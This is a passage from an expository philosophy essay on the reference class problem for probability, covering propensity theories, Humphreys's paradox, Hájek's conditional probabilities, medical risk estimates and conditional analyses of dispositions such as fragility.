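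Smith's doctor would like this answer, because if living things are chance set-ups, Smith has a propensity to reach sixty-one that stays the same whether an insurer classes him as an Englishman or a consumptive. In Hájek's terms, Giere's theory is meant to solve the metaphysical problem, but it leaves the epistemological problem unsolved because we still have to measure the propensity. As with the records of rainy days, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses could come from tosses that each had a propensity of 50%, or from an equal mix of tosses with propensities of 90% and 10%. To infer the propensity of one toss from the record, we have to assume that the tosses we counted were alike in everything that mattered. Making that assumption means choosing a reference class, and if we choose badly, our figure will be wrong even though the toss had a propensity of its own.

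It is also uncertain how many things have single-case propensities between 0 and 1. If the exact speed, spin and position of the die settle how it will land, then this throw has a propensity of 1 to land as it does. Giere accepted that only an indeterministic process has a real propensity between 0 and 1. Quantum events probably qualify, but it is harder to say whether a die throw does, and harder still for the state of a man's lungs over eleven years. If we left the exact speed and spin out of the description of the set-up, the die's propensity would be 1/6 again, but it would then depend on our description.

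In *The Matter of Chance* (1971), the British philosopher D. H. Mellor instead treated a propensity as a lasting property of a thing, such as a coin, which shows itself as a chance of heads whenever someone tosses it. This makes it natural to look for the source of the chance in the thing's physical make-up, particularly its symmetry. If a die is a uniform cube and the throw favours no face, each face should have the same chance, 1/6. We can work out this number without counting any throws, and it applies to a single throw.

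If we appeal to symmetry, we still have to choose a description, because a thing can be symmetrical in one respect and not in another. The two sides of a coin are alike in shape and weight, which suggests 50%, but one of them faces up at the start of the toss, and the 350,757 tosses suggest that this affects the result. We need to know which asymmetries affect the outcome, just as we needed to know which facts about Smith were relevant. Many chances also can't be worked out from symmetry. We can't get the 1/4 for Popper's loaded die from its shape, and there is no symmetry between Smith's reaching sixty-one and his dying before then that would give us a probability.

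### The state of the whole world

We could try to avoid the problem of incomplete descriptions by including every condition. Popper moved towards this view late in his life, and the British philosopher David Miller stated it most fully. For Miller, a propensity strictly belongs to the complete state of the universe at a time. Smith's propensity at noon today to reach sixty-one depends on his lungs, his doctor, his enemies and the drug that a laboratory abroad is about to discover. Since the universe is in only one state at noon, nobody has to choose a reference class, and Smith has exactly one probability of reaching sixty-one. That probability will change as the world does, which seems right, since his prospects may really be worse next week.

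The complete state of the universe never occurs twice. Gillies objects that we therefore can't test a claim about such a propensity by repeating the conditions, which makes the theory metaphysical, whereas Popper wanted a scientific one. Smith's survival is a single event, and it is compatible with any propensity above zero. One of Wesley Salmon's requirements for any interpretation of probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is ascertainability, which means that there must be some method by which we could in principle find out the probabilities. It isn't clear that Miller's propensities meet this requirement.

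A follower of Miller can say that scientists who repeat an experiment are guessing that the differences between Monday's universe and Tuesday's don't affect the result. Combined with such a guess, a claim about the whole universe leads to predictions that we can test. But then the guess determines which trials we count together, and a scientist who guesses wrongly will get a frequency that doesn't match the propensity on either day.

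James Fetzer, an American philosopher, tried to keep single-case propensities without making them depend on the state of the whole universe. He attributed them to all the conditions that are causally relevant to the outcome. The moons of Jupiter make no difference to Smith's lungs, so we can leave them out. If the same relevant conditions occur again, the propensity is the same, and in principle we can compare it with a frequency.

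To use Fetzer's theory, we would need a complete list of the relevant conditions. If we miss one, we will mix cases with different propensities and mistake their average for the propensity of each. The list is also hard to draw up without already knowing some propensities, because a condition is relevant only if it changes the propensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* make a similar point about reference classes in general. Intuitively, all the evidence relevant to a man's longevity determines the right class for him, but it is unclear what is relevant "without appeal to probabilities". Fetzer's complete list would in effect pick out one of Salmon's homogeneous classes, and checking that the list is complete would be just as hard as checking that the class is homogeneous.

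Doctors face this difficulty whatever they take a probability to be. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* considers a doctor who thinks that his patient has a 10% chance of a stroke in the next five years. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had asked whether such a figure describes a physical propensity or a degree of belief. The paper argues in reply that the real problem is deciding which objective facts should constrain the doctor's belief. Even if a propensity of exactly 10% exists in the patient's arteries, the doctor can't observe it directly. He has to estimate the risk from patients who resemble this one in only some respects.

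### The "no-theory theory"

Hájek argues that propensity theorists can escape the reference class problem only by saying very little about what propensities are. If they explain propensities by the frequencies that certain conditions would produce, an event has a propensity for each set of conditions that fits it. If they explain propensities by symmetries, the propensity depends on which symmetries they count. Some theorists avoid both problems by saying only that a propensity is the physical tendency, of a certain strength, of a particular situation to produce a particular outcome. An event can then have one probability of its own, but Hájek calls this a "no-theory theory" because it doesn't explain what that probability is, where its value comes from, or why it should obey the rules of probability.

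The best reply, I think most physicists would say, is that science is full of quantities nobody has defined in other terms.

We understand electric charge through the laws in which it appears and the instruments that measure it, without defining it in terms of something else. Elliott Sober, an American philosopher of biology, accepts the "no-theory" label for his view of objective probability on roughly these grounds.

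Radium shows how strong this reply can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the probability that a radium atom decays in one year as roughly 0.0004. About 37 billion atoms decay every second in a gram of radium, so physicists can measure the rate very precisely. On the usual understanding of quantum theory, nothing about a particular atom, such as its age or history, makes it more likely than its neighbours to decay next. We can therefore say that this one atom has a probability of 0.0004, and nobody will propose a narrower class with a different figure. The propensity theorist doesn't need to define the propensity here, because physics specifies which conditions matter and how much.

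We have no comparable theory for Smith. Doctors can name many things that affect his survival, but they have no law for calculating a probability from the state of his body, and no grounds for saying that the remaining differences between patients are irrelevant. If we say that he has a propensity to reach sixty-one, we are assuming that a complete theory would give its value. That may be true, but until somebody has such a theory, Hájek's charge seems fair for Smith, even though it is weak for radium.

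### Humphreys's paradox

Paul Humphreys, an American philosopher of science, raised a different difficulty in 1985. A propensity works forwards in time, from the conditions to the outcome they produce, but the rules of probability also let us calculate the probability of the conditions given the outcome.

A standard example is a factory that makes frisbees on two machines. The new machine makes 800 a day, 1% of them defective, and the old one makes 200 a day, 2% of them defective.

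| | Defective | Sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New machine | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Old machine | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Both machines | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

An inspector picks a frisbee at random and finds that it is defective. Bayes's theorem, which follows from the ratio formula for conditional probability, gives the probability that it came from the new machine:

P(new given defective) = P(defective given new) × P(new) / P(defective) = (0.01 × 0.8) / 0.012 = 2/3.

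The table also gives 2/3, since 8 of the 12 defective frisbees came from the new machine. We can sensibly say that the new machine has a 1% propensity to make a defective frisbee. But a defective frisbee has no 2/3 propensity to have come from the new machine. It either came from there or it didn't, and its condition now can't affect where it was made. So 2/3 is a valid probability that doesn't seem to be a propensity.

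Humphreys went further and derived a contradiction. To see how, suppose that the factory makes one frisbee, and that a random device sends the plastic to the new machine with a propensity of 0.8. Whether the frisbee turns out to be defective comes later, so it can't influence the device. It is then natural to say that the propensity for the device to choose the new machine is still 0.8, given that the frisbee will be defective. Now calculate the probability that the device chooses the new machine *and* the frisbee is defective:

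- Starting from the machine, it is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008.
- Starting from the defect, it is 0.012 × 0.8 = 0.0096.

The rules of probability require these to be equal, so either propensities don't obey the rules, or something is wrong with the 0.8 in the second calculation. In Humphreys's own example, a light source emits a photon that may or may not hit a half-silvered mirror, and only a photon that hits the mirror can pass through it. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a photon hit the mirror, given that it passed through, is 1. But the photon's propensity to hit the mirror was less than 1, and passing through afterwards could not have raised that propensity.

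Gillies replies that the long-run theory has no difficulty with the frisbees. The repeatable conditions are the factory's day of production and the inspector's random choice. If we repeat these conditions many times, about two-thirds of the defective frisbees the inspector picks will have come from the new machine. The 2/3 describes what the whole arrangement would produce, so we don't have to suppose that a defect affects the past. Gillies concludes that the paradox doesn't force us to give up the standard rules. His reply depends on his having already given up single-case propensities, so Giere and Miller can't use it.

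Defenders of single-case propensities have tried other ways to avoid the contradiction. McCurdy (1996), in *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities*, asks what a conditional propensity could mean when the condition comes after the event. One possible reading starts with the factory before production begins, when it has a propensity of 0.012 to make a defective frisbee and a propensity of 0.008 to make a defective one with the new machine. Both propensities are for events that haven't happened yet, and the ratio of the second to the first is 2/3, as Bayes's theorem requires. On this reading the 0.8 is wrong, so there is no contradiction. But the ratio of two propensities may not itself be a propensity, just as the ratio of two heights is not a height.

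In *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, Humphreys describes four interpretations of single-case conditional propensities and argues that a version of the paradox remains for each, despite the replies by Gillies, McCurdy and Miller. He concludes that propensities can't be a satisfactory interpretation of standard probability theory. Propensities could still be real, however. Fetzer, for example, kept them and worked with the logician Donald Nute on different rules for them.

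Part of the trouble may come from the notation. Schwarz, in *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox*, points out that people use "P(A/B)" for different things. Sometimes B is the set-up in which A has its probability, as in the probability of heads when someone tosses a coin. At other times, the expression stands for the ratio that usually defines conditional probability. "Defective, when the new machine runs" makes sense in the set-up reading, and doesn't require any probability that the machine will run. "New machine, when defective" makes no sense there, because being defective isn't a set-up that produces machines. The ratio reading allows both expressions. Schwarz thinks that confusing the two readings leads to the paradox, and that von Mises's theory needs the same distinction.

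A more radical response is to reject the assumption that propensities are probabilities. Suárez (2011), in *Propensities and Pragmatism*, calls this assumption the "identity thesis" and blames it for the paradox. Suárez (2014), in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, argues that Gillies's long-run theory makes the same assumption and so faces a variant of the paradox. If the assumption is false, the machines can have propensities that explain the probabilities in the table without each of those probabilities being a propensity. The 2/3 is then a number we calculate from what the machines do, so we don't need to find anything with a propensity of 2/3.

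This is a plausible way to keep propensities, but it weakens the case that they solve the reference class problem. Many of the single-case probabilities people want run from an effect back to its cause. A doctor asks whether a patient with a positive test has the disease, and Judge Weinstein wanted to know how much heroin Shonubi had carried on trips that were already over. A complete list of forward propensities wouldn't be enough to calculate these probabilities. For the patient, we would also need to know how common the disease is among people like him, which requires deciding which people are like him.

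### Eagle's objections

Eagle (2004), in *Twenty-one arguments against propensity analyses of probability*, collects these and other difficulties. He concludes that any account of probability as a kind of disposition will either fail to explain what probability is or explain it in a way that makes it useless for science and for guiding belief.

Determinism is one difficulty for this theory. Nineteenth-century physicists calculated the probability that gas molecules would be in one half of a box, while assuming that deterministic laws governed every collision. Their probabilities were useful and well confirmed. If propensities between 0 and 1 exist only where the laws leave the outcome open, those probabilities were not propensities, and the theory doesn't cover much of science's use of probability. A long-run theorist can count them as propensities, because a deterministic process can still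 produce steady frequencies when its starting conditions vary. But the probabilities then depend on which range of starting conditions we count as repeating the experiment.

It is also unclear whether propensities explain anything. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Saying that a die lands on six a quarter of the time because it has a propensity of 1/4 to do so may explain just as little. A defender can answer that the propensity lets us predict new things, such as how often two sixes will come up in a row, and that we can sometimes find its physical basis, such as a piece of lead under one face. This is a reasonable answer for the die, although the lead then explains most of the die's behavior, rather than the propensity.

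For someone who has to act, the most important objection is about how propensities should guide belief. If we know that the probability of rolling a six is 1/6, we should be about one-sixth confident of a six. The American philosopher David Lewis called a more careful version of this the Principal Principle, and held that any account of objective probability had to make sense of it. He let others posit unexplained features of the world, but asked them to "play fair in naming your whatnots". They had to show that knowing about such a feature should affect what we believe before they could call it "chance".

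Single-case theorists find this hard to show. Suppose a bookmaker offers slightly better than 5 to 1 against a six with the fair die. A gambler who takes the bet a thousand times can justify it by the profit she expects to make. If she asks why she should expect a profit, the single-case theorist replies that the thousand throws together have a strong propensity to produce one. This doesn't explain why the strength of a propensity should affect her expectations at all. The long-run theorist can at least point to the frequencies that fair dice produce over repeated throws. Such frequencies give an insurer with thousands of similar policies a good reason to use the propensity when it sets its prices, but they help Smith much less, since Smith has only one life and is deciding whether to buy one annuity.

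## Is every probability conditional on something?

Besides frequencies and physical propensities, philosophers have taken probabilities to be shares of equally possible cases, measures of how far some evidence supports a hypothesis, or a person's degrees of confidence. Hájek argues that none of these interpretations gives John Smith a single probability of reaching sixty-one in a useful way. He thinks that every interpretation informative enough to guide our beliefs has its own version of the reference class problem, and that those that avoid the problem do not make clear why probabilities should guide anyone.

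### Counting possibilities

On the classical interpretation, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. Three of a die's six faces are even, so the probability of rolling an even number is 3/6. Classical theorists decide which cases are equally possible by using what the economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference: if we have no reason to favour any of several alternatives, we should give them the same probability.

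Suppose we know only that the sides of a square are between 0 and 1 metre long. We have no reason to favour the lower half of this range over the upper half, so the probability that the sides are at most half a metre long seems to be 1/2. But we could also say that the square's area is between 0 and 1 square metre. If we divide that range into four equal parts and favour none of them, the probability that the area is at most a quarter of a square metre is 1/4. A square has an area of at most a quarter of a square metre exactly when its sides are at most half a metre long, so we have given one event two probabilities.

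The list of alternatives acts as a reference class here. We could choose between the lists if we knew how someone had made the square. If a machine picks a length at random and then cuts the square, 1/2 is right. But then the answer comes from facts about the machine, and the principle of indifference was meant for cases where we have no such facts. The choice of list matters even for a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if we count the ways a coin could land, we should presumably include its edge, which would make the classical probability of heads 1/3.

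### Evidence and language

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to develop a logic of partial support, in which evidence that doesn't entail a hypothesis can still support it to a definite degree. He called this degree the hypothesis's logical probability, and it always depends on the evidence. The evidence that Smith is English gives one probability that he will survive, and the evidence that he has tuberculosis gives another. Carnap advised people to use all the evidence they have, but Smith's doctor and his insurer have different evidence, so they could both follow this advice and get different probabilities.

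Logical probability also depends on the language in which we describe the evidence. Suppose we draw two marbles from a bag and can describe each only as red or not red. One of Carnap's methods assigns a probability of 1/3 each to drawing zero, one, or two red marbles, and splits the 1/3 for one red marble equally between red first and red second. The probability that the first marble is red is then 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Given that the first is red, the probability that the second is also red is (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

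Now add the word "heavy" to the language, so that there are four kinds of marble: heavy red, light red, heavy non-red and light non-red. Ignoring order, two marbles can combine these kinds in ten ways, and the same method gives each combination a probability of 1/10. Both marbles are red in three of the ten. The probability that the second is red, given that the first is, therefore falls to (3/10) / (1/2), or 3/5, even though we have learned nothing new about the marbles or the bag. A defender of logical probability might say that there is one correct language for describing marbles, perhaps that of a finished physics, but we don't have that language and couldn't use it to advise Smith.

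### Degrees of belief

For a subjectivist, a probability is somebody's degree of belief, or *credence*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held the most permissive version of this view. He required only that a person's credences be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Suppose I am 80% confident that Smith will reach sixty-one and 30% confident that he won't. I should be willing to pay 80p for a bet that pays £1 if he does, and 30p for a bet that pays £1 if he doesn't. If I buy both, I spend £1.10 and get back exactly £1, whatever happens to Smith.

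De Finetti's view avoids the reference class problem, since Smith's probability is just a given person's degree of confidence. But someone can be coherent and 99% confident that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as she is 1% confident that it won't. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, uses this example to argue that credences can be coherent without reflecting any evidence, and so can't guide a doctor.

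De Finetti partly answered this by showing that if people treat the cases in a series as interchangeable, and none of these people is dogmatic, their credences will converge as the records grow. But anyone who treats Smith as interchangeable with other consumptives, and not with other Englishmen, has chosen a reference class.

Many subjectivists therefore add constraints. A common one is to defer to an expert, so if I know only that the expert's probability for rain is 70%, mine should be 70% too. The expert may be a person, a table of frequencies or, in Lewis's Principal Principle, the objective chance itself. Hájek objects that people who defer to an expert inherit the expert's reference class problem. An actuary with records of Englishmen tells Smith 80%, a chest physician with records of consumptives tells him 30%, and he can't match his credence to both. If he defers to the objective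 chance instead, he needs an account of what that chance is, and propensity theorists disagree about whether he has such a chance.

### Starting from conditional probability

Hájek's own proposal is to stop looking for a probability that depends on nothing. The ratio formula defines conditional probabilities from unconditional ones, but Hájek would start with the conditional ones. Several people had already written axioms for a theory of this kind, including Popper and the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi. Its main rule is:

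P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C).

If P(B given C) is greater than 0, we can divide both sides by it and recover the old ratio, with C as an extra condition throughout. Ordinary calculations therefore give the same results.

Hájek compares asking for the probability of X without a condition to asking for a distance without a frame of reference. In the theory of relativity, observers who move relative to each other can measure different distances between the same two events and all be right. Similarly, Smith's survival can, without contradiction, have a probability of 80% given that he is English and 30% given that he has tuberculosis. If Hájek is right, "the probability that this model misbehaves" is incomplete until someone names a condition.

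He supports the proposal with cases in which a conditional probability seems to exist although the unconditional ones don't. Suppose an urn contains 90 red balls and 10 white ones. The probability that Joe draws a red ball, given that he draws a ball at random from the urn, is plainly 90%. To get this from the ratio, we would need the probability that Joe draws a ball at random from the urn, and the probability that he does so and gets a red one. We know nothing about Joe or his plans, and those probabilities may not exist.

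A supporter of the ratio definition can reply that Joe's plans don't matter. Let d be the probability that he draws at random. The probability that he draws at random and gets a red ball is 0.9d, and 0.9d / d is 90% for every d above 0. This is a good reply if d has a value we don't know, but it fails if d has no value, as Hájek thinks is possible, because then the ratio is undefined.

Hájek also argued in 2003 that defining conditional probability as a ratio fails when the condition has probability zero. Suppose a point falls at random on a perfect sphere. The equator has no area, so the probability that the point falls exactly on it is zero, and the ratio is undefined. Yet if the point falls on the equator, it seems to have a 50% probability of being in the western half.

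Some theories that start from conditional probability don't suit his purpose. In Popper's, every proposition has a probability given every other, including a tautology such as "either Joe draws or he doesn't". Popper's theory would therefore assign a probability to Joe's drawing a ball given only a tautology. Such a probability depends on no information, so it is hard to distinguish from an unconditional one. Rényi's theory fits the urn example better because it allows a limited list of conditions, which can leave out tautologies.

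Hájek claims that this dissolves the metaphysical problem, because if Smith never had a true unconditional probability, there is no need to find it. He concedes that the epistemological problem remains.

### Does relativity make probability subjective?

Smith's probability can change with the condition without being a matter of opinion. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that if two people disagree about a chance or a relative frequency, at least one of them is wrong. If 30% of consumptive men aged fifty reach sixty-one, a doctor who puts the figure at 50% is mistaken, whatever his opinions or purposes. An insurer and a patient may have different reasons for choosing a condition, but once they have chosen the same one, their question has one answer.

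De Finetti wrote that "every evaluation of probability is conditional", meaning conditional on a person's psychology as well as on the information that person has. Easwaran replies in *Conditional Probabilities* that only the information could be a condition in the mathematical sense. A person's psychology is part of what makes her credences hers, not a proposition she could learn and use to update her beliefs.

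### Backgrounds and conditions

Easwaran uses the same distinction to argue against the wider claim that all probabilities are conditional. He agrees that most probabilities need a background, such as a person, an experimental set-up or a world with certain laws, but denies that this makes them conditional. As with Humphreys's frisbees, the rules of probability let us reverse a conditional probability, so anything we use as a condition must be able to have a probability. An experimenter's free decision to set up a coin toss doesn't have one.

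In his own example, an urn contains 3 white balls and 7 black ones, and someone draws two without putting the first back. The probability that the second ball is black is 7/10. Given that the first is white, it is (3/10 × 7/9) / (3/10), or 7/9. Both probabilities depend on the urn, but only the 7/9 is conditional on an event that itself has a probability. If we apply this to Joe, "he draws a ball at random from the urn" describes the set-up, and within that set-up the probability of red is an unconditional 90%. Hájek's example would then show that probabilities depend on a set-up, but not that conditional probability is basic.

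Easwaran makes a similar point about chances that depend on a world and a time. Suppose two worlds contain only coin tosses, and the chance of tails is 60% in one and 50% in the other. The first six tosses could land the same way in both worlds, but the chance of tails on the seventh would still differ. So a full record of what has happened so far can't always determine a chance, which must also depend on the world as a background.

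For actual frequencies, though, Easwaran thinks Hájek's conclusion is correct. We can count how many American men in their forties had heart attacks last year, or how many heart attack victims were American men in their forties. If we ask only about the men who smoked, we get a narrower class. The condition is the same kind of thing as the class, and a frequency with no class is only a count. The percentages in mortality tables are frequencies of this kind, so they are all conditional.

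For Smith, the distinction between backgrounds and conditions matters less than whether there is only one background. If chances depend only on the actual world and the present moment, Smith has one chance today of reaching sixty-one, since there is only one of each. If chances depend on set-ups, he may be in several at once, just as a tossed coin can be. We would then need to ask which set-up gives Smith his chance, and calling it a background would not answer that question.

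Hájek's dissolution has the same weakness. Physicists gave up on a single true distance between two events because the laws of physics are the same in every frame of reference of the relevant kind. Hájek needs a comparable reason to think that no condition is special. A follower of Miller could accept that all probabilities are conditional and still say that one condition, the complete state of the universe, gives Smith's real chance, while the others give averages. That would be a new answer to the metaphysical problem, written in Hájek's own notation. Hájek's proposal does more than rename the problem, because it removes the apparent conflict between 80% and 30%, but it doesn't prove that no condition is special.

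### A patient's risk

Doctors have to choose what to condition a probability on, whichever way this dispute ends. *Epidemiological Evidence* (Fuller 2020) discusses a Mayo Clinic chart about statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. In one low-risk population, 3 people in 100 will have a heart attack within ten years if nobody takes a statin, and 2 in 100 will if everybody does. Fuller thinks medicine usually treats the 3% as a physical propensity in each patient, which the drug lowers to 2%.

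Fuller objects that the trials didn't measure any such propensity. A hundred-sided die with three grey faces has a 3% propensity to land on grey, and we can discover this by examining the die. If we draw a ball from an urn in which 3 of the 100 balls are grey, we should also be 3% confident that it is grey, but this 3% is a fact about the urn and not about the particular ball, which is already grey or not. Fuller thinks patients are more like the balls. Patients' true risks may also differ greatly from the average, since the rate of heart attack or stroke ranges from below 1% to above 50% in common groups of patients.

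Fuller's solution is to treat the 3% as the credence a doctor should have if the study is the only evidence. A drug can't lower a patient's risk by changing what the doctor believes, so he uses two credences: 3% given that the patient goes untreated, and 2% given that she takes the statin. The doctor can compare them without claiming to know what the drug does inside the patient. This caution is sensible because the trials found only a net effect. A statin that prevented heart attacks in 3 people out of 100 and caused them in 2 others would produce the same figures as one that prevented a single heart attack.

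Devanesan replies that the doctor still has to decide which facts should constrain his belief. This applies to the 3% too, since the patient may also smoke, have diabetes or be an athlete. Fuller suggests that the doctor could start from 3% and update on further evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the people who go on to have heart attacks smoke, compared with a fifth of the others. A smoker's probability would then be (0.03 × 0.5) / (0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.2), or about 7%. But the doctor needs to know how common smoking is in both groups within this low-risk population, and if he takes those figures from a different population, he has to judge whether they apply to his patient. Fuller accepts that the credence reflects a fact about the population, and that this part of the problem is unsolved.

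Devanesan gives the example of a patient who takes two drugs. We may know how each works alone, but together their effects might add up, cancel out or do harm. He concludes that without evidence about the interaction, there is no credence a doctor can rationally adopt. This seems too strong, because the doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe both, and may know how often pairs of similar drugs interact badly. But that figure also comes from a reference class of drug pairs, and the doctor would have to decide which pairs are similar enough to include.

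The philosophers Helen Beebee and David Papineau proposed that the right credence is the probability relative to what a person knows about the set-up. On this view, Smith's doctor should use the probability given everything he knows about Smith, but there are usually no records of people who match a patient in all those respects. Devanesan therefore thinks that doctors should use the frequencies they do have to build a model of causes, and estimate the probability from that model. For Smith in Madeira, the model would have to include how the climate affects tuberculosis and whether the effect is different for Englishmen, neither of which can be determined from Venn's two percentages.

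## Can a thing have a disposition when no context is named?

We call a glass fragile without saying how hard someone would have to hit it. Fragility is a *disposition*, a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. The triggering condition, such as a blow, is the *stimulus*, and the behaviour that shows the disposition, such as breaking, is the *manifestation*. "This glass is fragile" seems complete and seems to describe the glass alone, whereas a probability of breaking, if Hájek is right, is incomplete until someone names a condition. One might hope to describe an AI model's tendencies in the same way as the glass's fragility. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) defines those tendencies as dispositions, and so as "stable, intrinsic" features.

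Speakers sometimes leave the condition unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that someone who calls arsenic poisonous usually means poisonous to humans. Two vets might use the same word to mean poisonous to dogs. "Fragile" may also depend on an unstated condition, and philosophers' attempts to define the word help show what that condition could be.

### What would happen if someone struck it

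In the 1930s Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule for the word "soluble": if we put a thing in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule is no help with a sugar lump that nobody ever puts in water. Most philosophers thought that the dry lump was soluble all along, so they turned to statements about what *would* happen. The result was the simple conditional analysis:

x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s.

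On this view, a glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted some version of the view. But C. B. Martin found a counterexample, which philosophers passed on by word of mouth for years before he published it in 1994.

Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, an electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. The wire would carry a current if a conductor touched it, so it is live according to the simple analysis, even though it is dead. The device can also run in reverse and make a live wire go dead when a conductor touches it. A *fink* is anything that gives a thing a disposition, or takes one away, just when the stimulus arrives. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that finks needn't be exotic, since a fast circuit breaker can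 cut off a live wire before enough current has flowed to electrocute anyone.

A *mask* stops a disposition from showing without removing it. The philosopher Alexander Bird gave the example of a poison that is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, and an antidote that saves them if they take it in time. *Teleological Dispositions* notes that the antidote can work even after the poison has begun to kill. Packing material similarly masks the fragility of a glass. The packed glass would survive if someone struck the parcel, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that the glass isn't fragile.

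A *mimic* makes a thing behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when something hits it. Suppose a man who hates styrofoam is within earshot and tears apart any dish he hears. The dish would end up broken if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, who defend the simple analysis, reply that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without its packing*. This makes the analysis consistent, but it means that a glass loses a disposition when we put it in a box, although nothing in the glass has changed. It also makes it harder to explain why we packed the glass.

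In each of these cases, we judge the thing without regard to its current surroundings. So whether a glass is fragile doesn't depend on where it is now, but it may still depend on a range of conditions we have in mind when we use the word. When we ignore the box, we imagine the glass on a table or in someone's hand, where it might suffer ordinary knocks and falls.

Many philosophers include such a range in the definition by saying that a fragile thing would break if struck *under standard conditions*. Critics object that this may be empty. If "standard" excludes anything that would prevent the breaking, the definition only means that the thing would break if struck, except when it wouldn't, which is true of everything. We can avoid this by listing the standard conditions, for example household accidents on Earth, but then we have named a context.

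### Lewis's repair

Lewis wanted to keep the conditional analysis but revise it to handle finks. He imagined a sorcerer who takes a liking to one glass from a production line. The sorcerer does nothing to the glass, but if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it tough. The glass therefore wouldn't break if struck. But it exactly matches the other glasses from the line, which are fragile, and Lewis thought that exact duplicates governed by the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions. He concluded that the sorcerer's glass is fragile too, even though it would stop being fragile if struck.

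A fragile glass has some property, perhaps a feature of its molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to make it break. Lewis called such a property a causal basis and used it to define dispositions. On his definition, a thing x is disposed at a certain time to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x then has an intrinsic property B that would, together with s, cause x to give r if x underwent s and kept B for long enough. B must also be all that x itself would contribute to causing r.

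The dead wire has no such property, so it isn't live, whatever the electro-fink would do to it. The sorcerer's glass does have one, and would break if it kept that property through the blow. The last part of the test excludes a glass that has only half of what it needs to break and would gain the other half when struck. Lewis considered a shorter test, in which we imagine the glass keeps *all* its intrinsic properties. He rejected it because such a glass couldn't bend, vibrate or crack, and so would never break.

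This repair handles finks, but Schlosser argues in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that it doesn't handle masks. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow and still doesn't break. Lewis thought this was a problem about particular words. In his view, we should define a poison as something disposed to kill people who swallow it *without its antidote*, and he suspected that choosing between this definition and talk of masks was only a matter of "book-keeping".

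He treated the styrofoam dish in a similar way. Fragile things usually break by a direct process that doesn't involve an angry man, and the word "fragile" seems to require that process. Other words, such as "lethal", have no such requirement. We call HIV a lethal virus even though it damages people's defences and other infections then kill them.

Lewis's reply to the problem of masks fits badly with his argument about the sorcerer, a tension the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. If a packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, but an exact duplicate on the table is, then duplicates can differ in their dispositions. Hájek raises another difficulty in *Minkish dispositions*, arguing that a thing can have a disposition that it *might not* display when the stimulus comes. If a struck glass has even a small chance of surviving, it may be false that it *would* break, but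 we would still call it fragile.

Lewis's definition also applies only after someone has specified the stimulus and the response, so it leaves open how hard a blow should break a fragile thing. And because a thing either meets the definition or doesn't, we can't use it to explain how one glass can be more fragile than another.

### A suitable proportion of cases

We could try to fix the stimulus exactly, for instance as a one-metre drop on Earth onto a surface of a certain hardness. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman think no single drop is an adequate test of fragility. They imagine a sturdy concrete block that survives almost anything but shatters if it lands on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and with the right force. If we had chosen that drop as our test, we would have to call the block fragile. We would also have to say that a crystal glass isn't fragile if it survived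 that drop but broke in all the others.

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, therefore replace the single conditional with many. With the same letters as before, their formula comes to this:

x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if, in a suitable proportion of s-cases, x would give r.

An s-case is one specific way for the stimulus to occur, with everything that could affect the outcome settled. For a drop, this includes the height, the angle, the floor and any packing. The concrete block breaks in very few of these cases and the crystal glass in nearly all of them, so the glass correctly counts as fragile and the block does not. A packed glass is still fragile, because it has no packing in many of the cases where someone drops it.

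The formula also explains degrees of fragility. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of the cases. Which proportion is suitable depends partly on who is speaking, so a removal firm may call something fragile that a demolition crew would not.

Chance also complicates the formula. Barbara Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of drop. Because it might survive any of them, on a strict reading there is no kind of drop in which it *would* break. The formula then implies that it isn't fragile at all. Real plates may be like this, since on some interpretations of quantum mechanics a dropped plate has a tiny chance of flying off sideways. Manley and Wasserman considered replacing "would" with "would probably". Vetter prefers to define each case finely enough to include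 the drop's outcome. The object then breaks in about 99% of the cases, and we can count them.

### Dispositions without a stimulus

Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* proposes leaving the stimulus out of the definition of a disposition. On her account, fragility is the disposition to break, and a fragile thing is one that can break easily. She points out that dictionaries define "fragile" in roughly this way, without mentioning what would happen if the thing were struck. Some dispositions also seem to have no stimulus. A man may be disposed to stutter, or a drainpipe to leak, without any particular event setting it off. Fragility has too many stimuli for a simple definition, because a glass can break when a spoon hits it or a soprano sings near it, and an old wooden chair may split when moved to a warmer room.

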